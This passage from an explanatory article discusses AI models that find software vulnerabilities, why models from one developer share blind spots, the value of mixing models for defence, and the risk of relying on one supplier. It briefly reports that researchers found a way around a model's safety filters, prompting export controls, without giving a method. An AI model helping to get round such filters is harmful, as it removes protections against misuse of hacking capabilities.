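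Real models are not independent, so a second one helps less than this. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and the company's Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent, so they missed about 190 and 342 respectively. Together they would miss only about 36 if their misses were independent, and about 190 if Opus found nothing that Mythos missed. The true figure is probably closer to 190, because the same company trained both.

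Models from different developers may complement each other better. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, although Mozilla had been searching the browser with Claude models all year. Neither result separates the benefit of variety from the benefit of a newer or stronger model. Fort's test separates them better, because the ranking of the models changed with the task. One model correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the faulty OpenBSD code robust.

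Blind spots matter most when security is nearly flawless, because the few remaining flaws are the ones every defender's tools have missed. In the six-case comparison, the very capable AI succeeds in 0.1 percent of its attempts against near-flawless security. If the flaws are unrelated, it would average about one break-in a month. But if all 10,000 organisations run the same software, the same average could mean a 0.1 percent chance that one flaw lets it into every organisation it attacks.

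Defenders who rely on one supplier can also all lose their tools at once. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and its public version after researchers found a way around the filters. Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*.

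A mix of models reduces these dangers, but it means several developers must build systems that are good at hacking, which gives thieves more models to steal. More models also produce more reports for maintainers who already have too many.

Defenders can get some of the benefit of having many models without giving every organisation access to all of them. A few trusted groups could search the same software for flaws with different models and share the fixes. Schneier expects this kind of sharing to favour defenders, because one AI's discovery can quickly protect everyone who uses the affected software. He also warns that attackers will try to infiltrate the networks that defensive AIs use to share information.
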